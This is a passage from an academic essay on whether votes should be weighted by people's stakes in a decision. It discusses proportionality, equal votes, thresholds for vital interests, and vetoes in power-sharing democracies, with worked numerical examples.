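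An official could guess that result without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would still want a vote, because they think people have an interest in running their own lives and in being recognised as capable of doing so. This reason for voting is different from the one about missing information.

### Weight and power

A person can have weight but no voting power, that is, no chance of changing the result, like B and C in Angell and Huseby's example. This can happen even if nobody holds most of the weight. Suppose four people have weights of 2, 2, 2 and 1. At least two of the first three must vote the same way, which gives their side at least 4 of the 7 units, a majority. The last person therefore has no power, despite having a seventh of the weight.

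The theorem still holds in this case, since the side with 4 units at stake should beat the side with 3. Any change to the rule that let the last person decide a vote would sometimes make the option with the smaller total win. So to get the best results, weights should be proportional to stakes, whereas the proportionality principle, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey first state it, calls for power in proportion to stakes. They choose weights, and add that exactly proportional power is often impossible in small groups. With two voters, for example, either one has all the power or both have equal power.

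This is a reasonable choice if the aim is good results, but it weakens their argument from autonomy. The last person's stake goes into the sum, yet they have no more control over the decision than if they had stayed at home.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the gap between weight and power matters little in large electorates. That is true if nobody holds a large share of the weight. Some blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, give users votes in proportion to the tokens they commit. These tokens are also called stakes, but in a different sense from the one used here. Zhang, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Swimming with Whales* that a few large holders may completely control decisions in these systems without owning all the tokens. If one person has 51 per cent of the votes, that person decides every majority vote, however many small holders there are.

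### When people do not vote their interests

The theorem assumes that each person votes for the option that is best for him or her. Some people vote for what they think is best for everyone, but this does no harm if they are right. If the best option would win when everyone voted selfishly, it will still win when some of its opponents vote for it instead.

Mistakes are more serious, and weighting can magnify them. In the Cambridge example, renters have about 92 per cent of the weight. If 46 per cent of them voted no because they wrongly believed that taller buildings would push up their rents, the proposal would fail. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that good public debate will correct false beliefs about what policies do. They see nothing wrong with letting well-informed people who still disagree vote on their own beliefs.

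The theorem also requires everyone with a stake to vote. In a large electorate, one person's chance of changing the result is tiny, so a purely selfish person would usually not vote. The theorem therefore assumes that people choose selfishly between the options but vote anyway. Berndt Rasmussen suggests compulsory voting.

When votes are equal, abstention can sometimes have the same effect as weighting votes by stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a 40 per cent minority with a lot at stake and a 60 per cent majority with little. If the whole minority votes, it wins when more than a third of the majority stays at home. But people also stay at home because they are ill, busy or discouraged, so turnout is a poor measure of stakes.

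Young children and future people have stakes but cannot vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give their share of power to trustees. They would not simply give children's votes to parents, because parents may have no special insight into their children's long-term political interests. On the main political questions, they would spread the children's share across the whole electorate. This treats all adults alike but leaves the balance of votes unchanged, so children benefit only if adults choose to vote on their behalf.

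### Comparisons, errors and long lists of options

Weights make sense only if a unit of interest means the same for one person as for another. In the cycle example, doubling voter 3's numbers leaves that voter's ranking unchanged, but the totals become 18 for A, 16 for B and 18 for C, so B falls from first place to last. When f(I) = I, officials need to compare only differences in interest, so adding 100 to all of one voter's numbers would change nothing. With a concave f, the same addition would reduce that voter's weight, so officials must also compare how well off people are overall.

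Small errors in the weights do limited damage. In the Cambridge example, renters have a hundred times as much at stake as homeowners, but any estimate above nine times gives the right result. More generally, Flanigan and colleagues prove that if errors inflate some people's weights relative to others' by a factor of at most δ, the worst-case ratio between the best option's total welfare and the winner's grows by at most the same factor. With two options, an official who misjudges relative stakes by up to a factor of three can make the wrong one win, but the winning side will always have at least a third as much at stake as the losing side. This protects against honest imprecision, but offers little protection if an official can exaggerate a favoured group's stakes a hundredfold.

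Having more than two options causes a deeper problem if each voter gets only one weight. Suppose three equal factions each have a different favourite among A, B and C, and all rank D second. D might be almost as good as each faction's favourite, which would make it easily the best compromise, or it might be worthless to everyone. In both cases the rankings are the same and all voters have equal stakes, so weighting the ballots cannot distinguish the two cases.

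Flanigan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that, with *m* options, any rule that doesn't use chance has a worst-case ratio of at least *m* − 1, however it weights the voters. With equal votes the ratio has no upper limit, because the minority's stakes can be arbitrarily large. Weighting the votes lowers it to at most *m* if the option with the most weighted first choices wins. A particular kind of lottery lowers it to roughly the square root of *m*. Most other common voting rules gain nothing from weights in the worst case, because they can elect an option that nobody ranks first. These results describe the worst case, and Flanigan and colleagues note that the other rules may do much better in typical elections.

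Finally, the theorem concerns only the options on the ballot, so even perfect weights leave power with whoever writes the list.

### How much equal votes lose

Equal votes often do no harm even when stakes are unequal. Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, studies votes between two options. The price is the share of expected welfare that a group loses by treating all ballots alike, compared with the best rule available. Each voter gains their stake if their preferred option wins and loses the same amount if it doesn't.

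Suppose three people have stakes of 10, 1 and 1, and each is equally likely to prefer either option. Each gains their stake if they get their way and loses it otherwise. The best rule lets the first person decide, for an expected welfare of 10. Under equal votes, each person gets their way three times in four, for an expected welfare of 6, which is 40 per cent lower. If the stakes are instead 6, 3 and 3, equal votes lose no welfare, because any two people together have at least half of the total stake.

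Azrieli proves that the price never falls as stakes become more unequal, provided that everyone is equally likely to prefer a given option and each person would gain as much from winning as they would lose from losing. The price also tends to be highest when opinion is evenly divided. If each person in the example has a 90 per cent chance of preferring the same option, it falls from 40 per cent to about 13 per cent, because most votes will be lopsided. But when some people are more likely than others to prefer a given option, making stakes more equal can raise the price.

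The worst case is an evenly divided electorate in which one person has nearly everything at stake. That person's vote matters only when the others split evenly. With about 10,000 others, this happens less than once in a hundred votes, so the loss is about 99 per cent, which means only that the person does hardly better than with a coin toss. If getting one's way counted as a gain and not getting it counted as zero, the loss in the same case would be about half.

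In another respect, the model overstates how well equal votes do, because it assumes that people's preferences are independent. In the Cambridge example, everyone with a large stake is on one side and everyone with a small stake is on the other. Equal votes then do worse than a coin toss, because they are certain to select the option with the much smaller total stake.

How much weight a representative should have also depends on whether residents' preferences are correlated, not just on the district's population. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point to work on these weights by the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson. Suppose all residents have the same stake, and each representative votes with the majority of their district. If residents' preferences are like independent coin tosses, a district with four times as many people typically has only twice the gap between supporters and opponents,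 so its representative should have about twice the weight. If the residents of each district all want the same thing, the larger district's representative should have four times the weight.

A group can sometimes recover the lost welfare without giving anyone a larger vote in advance. In *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) study rules that let people report how much they care but treat everyone's report alike. They prove that such rules cannot improve on counting votes for two people, but sometimes can for three or more.

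In their example, two people will almost always either gain 10 or lose 100 from a project, and a third will almost always gain or lose 1. If the group only counts votes, it should require unanimity, because a single opponent may well face a loss of 100. The expected gain is then about 2.6. A better rule also approves the project when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises the expected gain to 5, almost as much as any rule could achieve.

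The third person would then be tempted to block the project by reporting −100 instead of −1. To remove the temptation, the rule must also approve the project when all three report −100, which almost never happens if people are honest. Exaggerating then doesn't improve the third person's chances. But the rule works only if everyone knows the exact odds of each person's gains and losses. Azrieli and colleagues note that no such rule can do better than counting votes if honesty has to be the best policy whatever the others report.

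## What counts as a stake

So far, stakes have been numbers of units, with no account of what a unit measures. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake by how a decision "differentially affects" someone's interests, and they mean interests in a flourishing life, not only financial ones. That definition is still incomplete, because a stake could be the strength of a person's preference or the decision's effect on their well-being, their control over their own life, or their advantage as a theory of justice defines it.

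Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a factory on the coast. An investor worth €1 billion would make €20 million from it. Forty poor people would have to leave the shore where their community has always fished. Each of them has €60,000, mostly in a house and a boat, and would be left with €10,000. If stakes were sums of money, the investor would have €20 million at stake and the forty together €2 million, so the investor would outvote them by ten to one.

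### Four ways to measure the same loss

Strength of preference has some appeal in small matters. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, describes five friends choosing a film. Annie has the most intense preference, because romantic comedies give her nightmares for days, and it seems fair to give her vote more weight. But the nightmares may justify the extra weight better than the intensity of her preference. Her friends would have less reason to defer to her if she merely had strong opinions about films. In the factory case, someone on another continent who is enthusiastic about industry might care more than anyone on the coast, while a resident who had been evicted several times might have stopped hoping for anything better. Weighting votes by strength of preference would give the enthusiast the larger vote.

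Measuring stakes by effects on well-being avoids this problem and shows why money is a poor measure. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that doubling a person's wealth does them the same amount of good however rich they are. On that assumption, each resident has about ninety times as much at stake as the investor, even before we count the loss of the community. But if the plan included enough compensation to make the residents exactly as well off elsewhere, they would have nothing at stake by this measure, and so no say in whether they had to leave.

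If what matters is control over one's own life, they would still have a great deal at stake, because they would lose the life they had chosen. Angell and Huseby take this view. For them, a stake depends on how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how much it affects those interests, and how important they are to the person. *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights* (Angell 2019) gives a more exact test of who has a stake, though not of its size. A person has a stake only if a decision affects plans they have chosen autonomously, or prevents them from forming or revising such plans. Autonomy requires the mental ability to choose, an adequate range of options, and freedom to carry out one's choice. Plans count only if people actually have them and the plans organise much of their lives. Losing the chance of an education would therefore give someone a stake, but losing a favourite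 brand of ice cream would not.

By this test the residents have a stake and the investor probably has none, since €20 million would hardly change how a billionaire lives. Unemployed people in the next town may also have a stake, if they would lack adequate options without the factory. But so would a billionaire who had spent twenty years trying to build this factory, so the test favours people with definite ambitions. Warren relies less on people's plans in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, where claims to inclusion grow with the effect on a person's essential interests, which include food, shelter, education and security.

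Brighouse and Fleurbaey prefer to measure stakes by a theory of justice. They argue that if stakes were measured any other way, voting by stakes would sometimes work against justice. On an egalitarian theory, the residents' loss would count for even more than its effect on their well-being alone, because they are already badly off. On a libertarian theory that prioritizes freedom of activity, the investor's freedom to build on land they had bought might outweigh anything the residents would lose.

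### Better or worse than what?

Measuring a stake requires comparing outcomes. Angell compares the options with the status quo, so a person has a stake if at least one option would make them better or worse off than they are now. Suppose both parties in an election promise to cut a pensioner's income by €1,000 a year. The pensioner has a stake by Angell's definition, but none if we compare the parties only with each other. The second comparison correctly implies that the pensioner's vote can't prevent the cut. But under it, anyone whom both parties treat equally badly would also lose their vote.

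Angell discusses a small minority whom both main parties ignore. Its members' lives will stay the same whoever wins, so even a comparison with the status quo gives them no stake. Angell thinks such cases are rare, because a minor party that served the minority would give its members a stake even if it had no chance of winning. Otherwise, one could compare the options with every possible alternative, but that brings back Goodin's worldwide electorate. One could also compare them with what people are morally entitled to, but that requires a theory of what they are owed.

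If there are more than two options, a voter's stake has to summarise several comparisons in one number. Flanigan and colleagues ask whether a voter who values three options at 1, 1 and 0 has more at stake than one who values them at 1, 0 and 0. The first voter does if a stake is the sum of the values, but the two have equal stakes if it is the highest value or the gap between the highest and the lowest. The gap fits the idea of a stake best, because someone who values the options at 100, 99 and 99 will do well whatever happens, yet the sum and the highest value would both give that person a very large weight.

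### Three rules for turning stakes into votes

Angell and Huseby call their own rule independent proportionality, because a person's weight in a decision depends on their stake in it and not on their say in other decisions.

In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) ask why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. They propose giving everyone the same total voting power, which Angell and Huseby call the equal quantum. Someone with property in both Australia and the United States could then vote in both countries, but only with fractions that add up to one vote.

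Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule, weights follow the effect on people's advantage, with whatever priority for the worst off justice requires.

Suppose a trader has 4 units at stake in each of ten decisions, one of them about a new road. A poor farmer has 10 units at stake in the road decision and none in the other nine. Suppose also that the farmer's stake counts double for reasons of justice.

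| Rule | Trader's weight on the road | Farmer's weight on the road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proportionality | 4 | 10 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Equal quantum | 1/10 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Justice-based stakes | 4 | 20 | 1 to 5 |

The equal quantum helps the farmer most, because the trader has to spread one vote over ten decisions. But it works against people who depend on many decisions. Someone who relies on the state for housing, health care, transport and income might have 10 units at stake in each of four decisions, and would get a quarter of a vote in each. A comfortable homeowner with 1 unit at stake in just one of them could put a whole vote into it. Such cases may be common because, as Angell notes, poor people are less able to buy private services when public ones are cut. Flanigan and colleagues find a related limit when voters divide a fixed amount of voting power among several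 issues. The guarantee against bad results weakens as the voters' total stakes become more unequal.

In Angell and Huseby's example, Albert, a French voter, and Brita, a Swedish voter, both have partners in Australia. If a French vote uses up 0.8 of a person's fair share of power over the world and a Swedish vote 0.5, the equal quantum would leave Albert 0.2 for Australian decisions and Brita 0.5. Angell and Huseby admit that the example is somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca give no clear account of how to measure a state's power.

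Goodin and Tanasoca also compare having many interests to having expensive tastes. Angell and Huseby reply that giving one person an extra say takes nothing from people the decision doesn't affect. This is true, but it does reduce the share of those who are affected. Any weight Albert gains in Australia leaves the Australians with less, so his claim has to rest on his stake there.

Angell later tries to reconcile proportionality with giving everyone the same lifetime total of votes. In Angell's example, Art will live through five elections and Bart through four, and each gets 100 votes to last a lifetime. Both have more at stake when young, because each election affects policy for years afterwards. Art therefore uses about 33 votes in the first election and Bart uses 40, and both use fewer each time after that. These figures correspond to stakes that fall in step with the number of elections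 a person has left. On that basis, Art has more at stake than Bart in the first election, by 5 to 4, yet gets fewer votes. Each man's votes follow his own stakes over his life, but proportionality is about how different people's votes compare in the same decision, and there the reconciliation fails.

Goodin does not always tie votes to stakes. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin points out that some laws affect citizens more than other laws do, yet every citizen has one vote on each, and suggests that a wider electorate could work similarly.

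### A misreading of justice-based stakes

Angell and Huseby object that justice-based stakes confuse how well off people are with how much a decision affects them. They imagine two people, A and B, who are equally well off from the point of view of justice, and a decision that will affect A hugely and B barely. According to Angell and Huseby, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule gives A and B equal stakes.

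Angell and Huseby take a stake to be the gap between the advantage a person has and the advantage they ought to have. But in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, a person's weight is the difference between their advantage under one option and under the other, after the function f is applied to each. Suppose A and B both have an advantage of 100, and f is the square root. One option leaves them there, and the other reduces A to 64 and B to 99. A's weight is 10 − 8 = 2 and B's is about 0.05, so A has about forty times B's weight. Angell and Huseby themselves quote the sentence in which Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by "the impact of decisions on individual advantage".

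A weaker version of the complaint still holds. If B would fall from 1 to 0 and A from 100 to 82, B's weight would be 1 and A's about 0.94. B would have slightly more say than A, even though B would lose 1 unit and A would lose 18. Someone could favour the worst off this much in tax policy and still doubt that they should get the same priority when votes are counted.

Angell and Huseby also worry that extra weight for the disadvantaged could backfire. A poor voter with mistaken views about justice might help elect someone whose policies make the voter poorer. The voter would then have more weight at the next election and could repeat the mistake. This could happen, but mistaken voters are a problem for any rule that relies on votes to produce good results.

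### Weights that assume a disputed view of justice

Angell and Huseby's stronger objection is that people disagree about justice, and a democracy should settle that disagreement by voting. If the weights already reflect one view of justice, part of the question has been decided against its opponents before they vote. Even people who share the view have had no chance to choose it. Applying the rule only where everyone agrees would not help much because, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues, people who agreed about justice would have little left to vote on.

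This objection is sound. An egalitarian and a libertarian who disagree about the factory also disagree about whether the residents or the investor have more at stake. Weighting votes by an egalitarian view of stakes would therefore settle much of their dispute before anyone voted.

But the objection also applies, to a lesser degree, to independent proportionality. Its measure of stakes, control over one's own life, is contested, and someone who cared more about religious duty would measure them differently. Angell and Huseby also hold that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, which is a kind of priority for the worse off, measured by autonomy instead of advantage. They deny that a principle for distributing autonomy is a principle of distributive justice, but voters could dispute both on much the same grounds. The more closely a definition of stakes resembles a full theory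 of justice, the more political questions it settles in advance.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's partial answer is that many theories of justice let people's interests depend largely on their own view of what is good for them. That would reduce disagreement about what each person has at stake, but not about how much priority the worst off should get.

Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers having voters do the weighing themselves. Before casting an equal vote, each citizen would weigh everyone's claims, including their own, by how much the decision affects the person making each claim. Citizens could then apply their own views of justice, and nobody would need an official measure of stakes. But the forty residents would depend on the conscience of people with little at stake, and weighted votes were meant to protect minorities who cannot rely on that.

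### Whether the rich gain votes

Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes could give the rich more say, because they may have large sums at stake in a single decision or something at stake in a great many decisions. The first problem is easier to answer, since a large sum need not be a large stake, and other people have valid interests in a factory's effects on wildlife, recreation and housing, as Angell and Huseby point out.

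The number of decisions is harder to deal with. Angell considers a superrich traveller whose worldwide plans would give them a vote in many more countries than ordinary people have. If such wealth is unjust, the injustice carries over into voting power. Angell replies that a principle of democratic inclusion doesn't also have to deliver justice. On this "thin" view, democracy may conflict with justice and sometimes give way to it. But governments correct unjust wealth mainly through taxes, property law and public spending, and the traveller would have extra votes on those decisions.

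Poor people's dependence on public services, however, raises their stakes, and which of the two effects is larger is an empirical question. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think an egalitarian society would have little need to vary votes with wealth, since nobody in it would be poor. They leave open whether giving poor people more votes would be a good remedy in an unequal society.

### Malicious interests

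Angell criticises one version of the all-subjected principle for giving would-be criminals a stronger claim to vote than law-abiding people, because the law frustrates more of what would-be criminals want to do. But Angell's own test seems to have a similar problem. It depends on how people choose their plans, not on what the plans contain, so a professional thief whose life revolves around burglary would have a stake in the law against it.

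Angell and Huseby's moral filter would exclude a thief's interest in stealing, but the thief should still have a say because thieves also have an interest in a fair trial and in not being burgled. The filter also can't control how people use their remaining weight. A resident who opposes a factory only because its workers would be foreigners gets no weight for that wish, but gets full weight for the house the factory threatens and can use that weight to vote out of spite.

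Some interests should not count as stakes even though they are not malicious. Warren argues that Nozick's rejected suitors have no claim to a vote on the woman's marriage, because letting some people impose an essential life choice on another would violate the equal moral worth on which self-government rests. The same reasoning would also exclude the neighbour who is disgusted by what other people read. Excluding people on this ground means ranking some interests above others before adding them up, so a person's total well-being cannot be the whole measure of their stake.

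### Voting on behalf of others

Brighouse and Fleurbaey base their case for trustees on the general principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. The principle covers children, future people and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Respect and autonomy require people to represent themselves whenever they can. Partly competent people should have power in proportion to their competence, and a trustee should hold the rest. If a fifteen-year-old has 4 units at stake in a school reform and the law treats fifteen-year-olds as half competent, the teenager would cast 2 units and a trustee would cast the other 2.

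The right trustee is whoever is most likely to represent the person's interests accurately, and who that is can vary with the subject. Parents control much of a child's daily life, but they already share control over education with teachers and officials. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's plan to spread children's votes across the electorate on the main political questions looks weak by this test, since many adults have interests that compete with children's. Trustees who also vote for themselves should at least be free to cast the two sets of votes in opposite directions.

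The choice of measure also affects who needs a trustee. Angell's example is Louise, a four-year-old who wants a driving licence. She has no stake in the driving laws by the life plan test, because she cannot yet choose plans autonomously. But closing her school might prevent her from ever developing that ability, and the test explicitly counts such effects. So even a measure based on control over one's life gives small children some stakes for trustees to represent.

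Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let the whole electorate represent future generations. They think it would be insulting to design institutions as if voters had no moral concern for the future, and that doing so might cause voters to lose that concern. Arrhenius instead suggests "guardian angels" who would vote in future people's interests. According to Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, his main finding is that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being across all lives.

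The theorem about weighted majorities helps explain how this could happen. If someone who might never exist has a stake equal to the whole value of their possible life, the weighted votes add up to total well-being. Enough possible people with lives barely worth living could then outvote everyone now alive. Guardian angels could avoid this by representing only people who will exist whichever option wins. But large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the angels might have hardly anyone left to represent.

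## Minimum stakes and vetoes for vital interests

Suppose a government wants to dam a river. The reservoir would flood villages where 1,000 people live. Each villager has 1,000 units at stake, because they would lose their home, fields and neighbours. Two million people in a distant city would each gain 1 unit from slightly cheaper electricity. Under weighted majority rule, the villagers have a total weight of 1 million and the city dwellers 2 million, so the dam goes ahead by 2 to 1.

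Many people would find this result intolerable, but it is no argument for equal votes, under which the villagers would lose by 2,000 to 1. If the units are accurate, the dam does twice as much good as harm. If units could be transferred, each city dweller could give up half a unit, which would fully compensate the villagers and still leave everyone in the city better off than before. But weighted voting doesn't require the city to compensate them. In a vote between the dam with compensation and the dam without it, the city and the villagers would each have 1 million units at stake. They would tie, because adding up stakes takes no account of who bears a loss.

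### Whether small gains should add up

Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow weights that favour the badly off, which helps the villagers up to a point. Suppose everyone starts with 1,100 units, and the dam would leave each villager with 100 and each city dweller with 1,101. If each person's weight is the change in the square root of their units, the villagers' weights total about 23,000 and the city's about 30,000, so the dam still passes. If the weights use the logarithm instead, which favours the badly off more, the totals are about 2,400 and 1,800, and the dam is rejected. With 2.7 million inhabitants, however, the city would win again. Weights of this kind raise the number of small gains needed to outweigh a large loss, but some number is always enough.

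Most people probably think instead that no number of slightly lower electricity bills can justify destroying someone's home to build the dam. This view is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose it is worse for three people to lose 500 units each than for one person to lose 1,000, worse again for nine people to lose 250 each, and so on, with the loss halving and the number of people tripling each time. After ten steps, 59,049 people lose about 1 unit each, which must then be worse than one person losing 1,000 units.

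Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps. The most plausible one to reject is the step at which the loss stops threatening a vital interest, such as life, health or basic freedom, on which a tolerable life depends. Someone who loses half their income may lose their home, but someone who loses a thousandth of it won't. The dam example is therefore an objection to any measure of stakes that lets small gains add up without limit, but a defender of proportional voice can drop that feature and keep the rest. They would then have to draw a line between vital interests and other interests.

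### Leaving out small stakes

A significance threshold sets a minimum stake below which a person gets no say. David Held, a theorist of global democracy, sorted effects into three classes. Strong effects concern vital needs such as health and housing, moderate effects concern people's ability to take part in the economic, cultural and political life of their community, and weak effects concern lifestyle and consumer choices. Held thought strong and moderate effects gave people a claim to a say. Warren, who bases the claim to a say on self-development and self-determination, similarly excludes disappointments such as not getting a seat at a new film.

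In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, the philosopher Carol Gould (2024) argues that people should have a right of "democratic input" into a decision if it could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. On her account, basic rights protect the conditions needed for any human activity at all, while other human rights protect the conditions for flourishing over time.

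If we set the threshold at 10 units, the city dwellers have no say. The villagers would decide alone even if the city had 200 million inhabitants. A threshold therefore solves the problem of numbers completely, as long as every stake on the other side falls below it.

But that result depends on applying the threshold to everyone, which Gould does not do. In Gould's theory, members of a community or institution have equal rights to decide on their shared activities, and the human rights test applies to outsiders. If the villages and the city belong to the same country, the city dwellers keep their votes as citizens. If the villages lie across a border, the test gives the villagers a way into the decision without removing anyone else from it. They might then get a hearing, a share of power proportional to the effect on them, or an equal vote. Gould thinks outsiders need full participation or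 representation in some cases where they are more affected than the decision makers. But including people whose vital interests are at stake does not protect them if everyone else stays in too. The villagers would lose by 2 to 1 with proportional shares, as before, and by 2,000 to 1 with equal votes.

Theorists also disagree about what people above the line should get. Fung and Gray describe a version in which everyone above it has an equal vote. This is easier for the officials, who only have to sort people into two groups. But it treats a stake of 10 units like a stake of 1,000, so 1,001 landowners who each stood to gain 10 units could outvote the villagers. Warren doubts that weighted votes could ever be legitimate, because most people would see them as creating different classes of citizen. Warren also expects that support for schools and hospitals would fall if the people who pay for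 them had less voting power than the people who depend on them.

### What happens at the line

No fact about the villages or the city makes 10 units the right threshold. Defenders can reply that every legal line, including the voting age, is somewhat arbitrary, and that a test based on human rights is less arbitrary than a number. That seems fair, but nearly everyone eventually reaches the voting age, and errors about a person's age are rare. Estimates of stakes will often be wrong, and small errors near a threshold have very large effects.

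Suppose each city dweller stands to gain 9 units instead of 1. Their combined stake is 18 million units, against the villagers' 1 million, but none of the city's stake counts. If the gain rises to 10 units, all 20 million units count and the city wins by 20 to 1. An official who misjudged an electricity bill by a tenth could therefore reverse the decision. Under plain proportional weights, an error of that size makes the wrong option win only if the two sides' stakes are already close.

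A threshold can work more gradually if only the part of a stake above 10 units counts. Each villager then has a weight of 990, so the villagers have 990,000 altogether. A city dweller with 10 units at stake has no weight, and one with 10.5 units has a weight of 0.5. If all 2 million city dwellers have 10.5 units at stake, their combined weight is 1 million, so the city wins once each person's stake reaches about 10.5 units. Each person's weight now changes smoothly, but the result still flips within half a unit of the threshold because so many people cross it together.

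Small harms can also add up for the same person. Suppose each permit for a quarry, road or well takes 9 units from every villager, and none gives the villagers a say. After 112 permits, each villager has lost 1,008 units, more than the dam would have taken. A government could avoid asking the villagers by dividing one harmful project into many small ones.

Adding up the effects of related decisions before applying the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it adds up gains as well as losses. Suppose the government plans ten dams, each of which would flood a different thousand people and give every city dweller 1 unit. City dwellers fall below the threshold for any single dam, so the villagers in each valley would decide on their own. But the whole plan gives each city dweller 10 units, which is enough to pass the threshold. The city then has 20 million units of weight against 10 million for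 the ten groups of villagers, and the plan goes ahead. The result is therefore controlled by whoever chooses whether to treat the dams as one decision or ten.

A more serious problem is that a small stake may be a small chance of something very large. Suppose the city's benefit is flood control, and the dam would reduce each inhabitant's risk of drowning by 1 in 100,000. If a life is worth 100,000 units, each person has 1 unit at stake, the same as with cheaper electricity. But among 2 million people, the dam would save about twenty lives. If we applied a threshold to each person's expected gain, we would ignore those lives. If we instead counted everyone whose life might be at stake, however small the chance, we would be close to Goodin's worldwide electorate again. Thresholds therefore work reasonably well for trivial conveniences, but badly for risks spread over many people.

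### Power to delay or block

A veto can also protect people. Everyone may vote, but a person or group whose vital interests are at stake can block the result. In *The State of Democratic Theory*, the political scientist Ian Shapiro proposes that people whose basic interests are threatened should be able to delay a decision, appeal against it or veto it, depending on the case. By basic interests he means the essentials people need to develop and survive as independent agents. The more a decision threatens these interests, the stronger the claim to such a power, though Shapiro thinks that beyond some point even this protection is not enough.

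Shapiro wants to reduce domination, so he also asks how easily people can escape a decision. A shareholder who dislikes what a company does can sell the shares. An employee usually can't leave so easily, so has a stronger claim to make the managers listen. But neither the size of a loss nor the difficulty of escape is enough unless a basic interest is at stake. White South Africans had more to lose from the end of apartheid than other South Africans did, but Shapiro denies that this entitled them to delay it. Simple proportionality would have given them a greater say, unless the measure of stakes already excluded unjust advantages.

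His example of a modest power concerns school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools. Parents who keep their children in public schools could delay or appeal against the scheme, and perhaps veto it, if the benefits promised to their children did not appear. The scheme's supporters would have to persuade the people it might harm, and the government would not have to judge the scheme itself.

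A power to delay the dam would give the villagers something to bargain with. Suppose the city would lose a tenth of its gain, or 200,000 units, for each year of delay. To avoid a year's delay, it would pay the villagers up to 200 units each, only a fifth of what each would lose from the dam. The value of a delay depends on how much the other side loses by waiting, which need not be related to what the villagers have at stake.

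A full veto is worth much more. The villagers need 1,000 units each to be no worse off, and the city could pay up to 2,000 each before the dam stopped being worthwhile. That leaves plenty of room for an agreement if money or new land can make up for what the villagers would lose. But if every villager has a separate veto, each has a reason to sign last. Once 999 have settled for 1,000 units each, the last could demand about a million. If the villagers instead decide by majority whether to use a shared veto, 501 of them could sell the valley over the objections of the other 499.

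Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, is much more pessimistic about rules meant to make people deliberate. He argues that people with strong preferences and plenty of money use such rules to bargain for what they want. A stubborn juror with time to spare can wear down the other eleven, and United States senators can use procedural rules to frustrate a majority. He also argues that democratic rules should reflect how many people want something rather than how intensely they want it. Otherwise, he says, the intense opposition of Southern whites would have justified abandoning Reconstruction, the attempt to secure the rights of freed slaves after the American Civil War.

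That example is a strong objection to weighting by intensity but a weaker one to weighting by stakes, since the freed slaves had at least as much at stake as the people who opposed them. Shapiro's warning about bargaining is harder to answer, because limiting vetoes to vital interests helps only if people can't pass off other interests as vital.

### Vetoes in divided societies

Several countries with deep ethnic or linguistic divisions have tried such limits. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) describes vetoes meant to protect each community's vital interests, including its language, religion, housing and employment. Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly can present a "petition of concern" against a proposal, which may then need support from both main communities to pass. They presented 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Thirteen were about justice, nine were about the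 Irish language and four were about flags, all matters on which one community might reasonably fear the other. But nineteen were about welfare reform, seven were about planning and five were about same-sex marriage. Two more were about abortion. A former leader of the unionist party that presented those two claimed that Irish nationalists had promised to vote for the party because of its position on abortion, so it is hard to see opposition to abortion as a vital interest of unionists in particular.

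Belgium's "alarm bell" has caused much less trouble. Either the Dutch or the French language group in the federal parliament can suspend a bill for thirty days, during which a government drawn equally from both groups has to find a solution. If the government fails, it will almost certainly have to resign. The groups hardly ever use the procedure, which can delay a bill but not block it. Bosnia has one veto that parties use often and another that they use far less, for "vital national interests". The Constitutional Court can review the second, and *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* suggests that this review may explain the difference. Three political systems can't establish that delay and outside review prevent abuse, since they differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits Shapiro's original preference for graded powers.

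The paper proposes that a vital interest should be necessary for a veto but not sufficient. A group seeking a veto would also have to give reasons that outsiders could accept, for example by showing that a bill violates human rights law. Northern Ireland moved in this direction in 2020, when its parties agreed that each petition must state its grounds and lead to fourteen days of consideration.

This test would stop a party from blocking welfare reform merely to gain an advantage, but it could also deny a veto to people with good reason to be afraid. In the paper's example, a bill would transfer the allocation of public housing to local councils, and a minority opposes it because councils have discriminated in the past. International law protects the right to adequate housing but does not specify which level of government should allocate it. The veto would therefore fail, and the minority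 would have to wait until a council violated its rights, even though it wanted the veto to prevent that. A better test would let the minority present evidence of past discrimination, though someone would then have to judge how likely it was to happen again.

### When both sides have a vital interest

The case for a veto is strongest when it protects a vital interest against a convenience. Suppose instead that the dam would supply clean water to 5,000 people whose wells are making them seriously ill, and that each of them also has 1,000 units at stake. Their combined stake is 5 million units, five times the villagers'. If the villagers can veto the dam and do so, the 5,000 people stay ill.

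Giving those people a veto as well doesn't help, because they need the government to act and a veto can only stop it from acting. If they could also veto a refusal to build the dam, no permitted option would be left. Tsebelis calls the people or bodies who must agree to a policy change "veto players". As he explains, every new policy departs from an existing one, which remains in place when the veto players disagree.

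The decision then depends on which outcome came first, even when the stakes are the same. Imagine that the dam already exists and supplies the 5,000 people with water. The villagers' families, who moved away when the valley flooded, want to remove the dam and return. If their lives without the valley are as bad as the villagers' would be in the original case, the stakes are the same. But removing the dam is now the change, so the 5,000 people can veto it and the dam stays.

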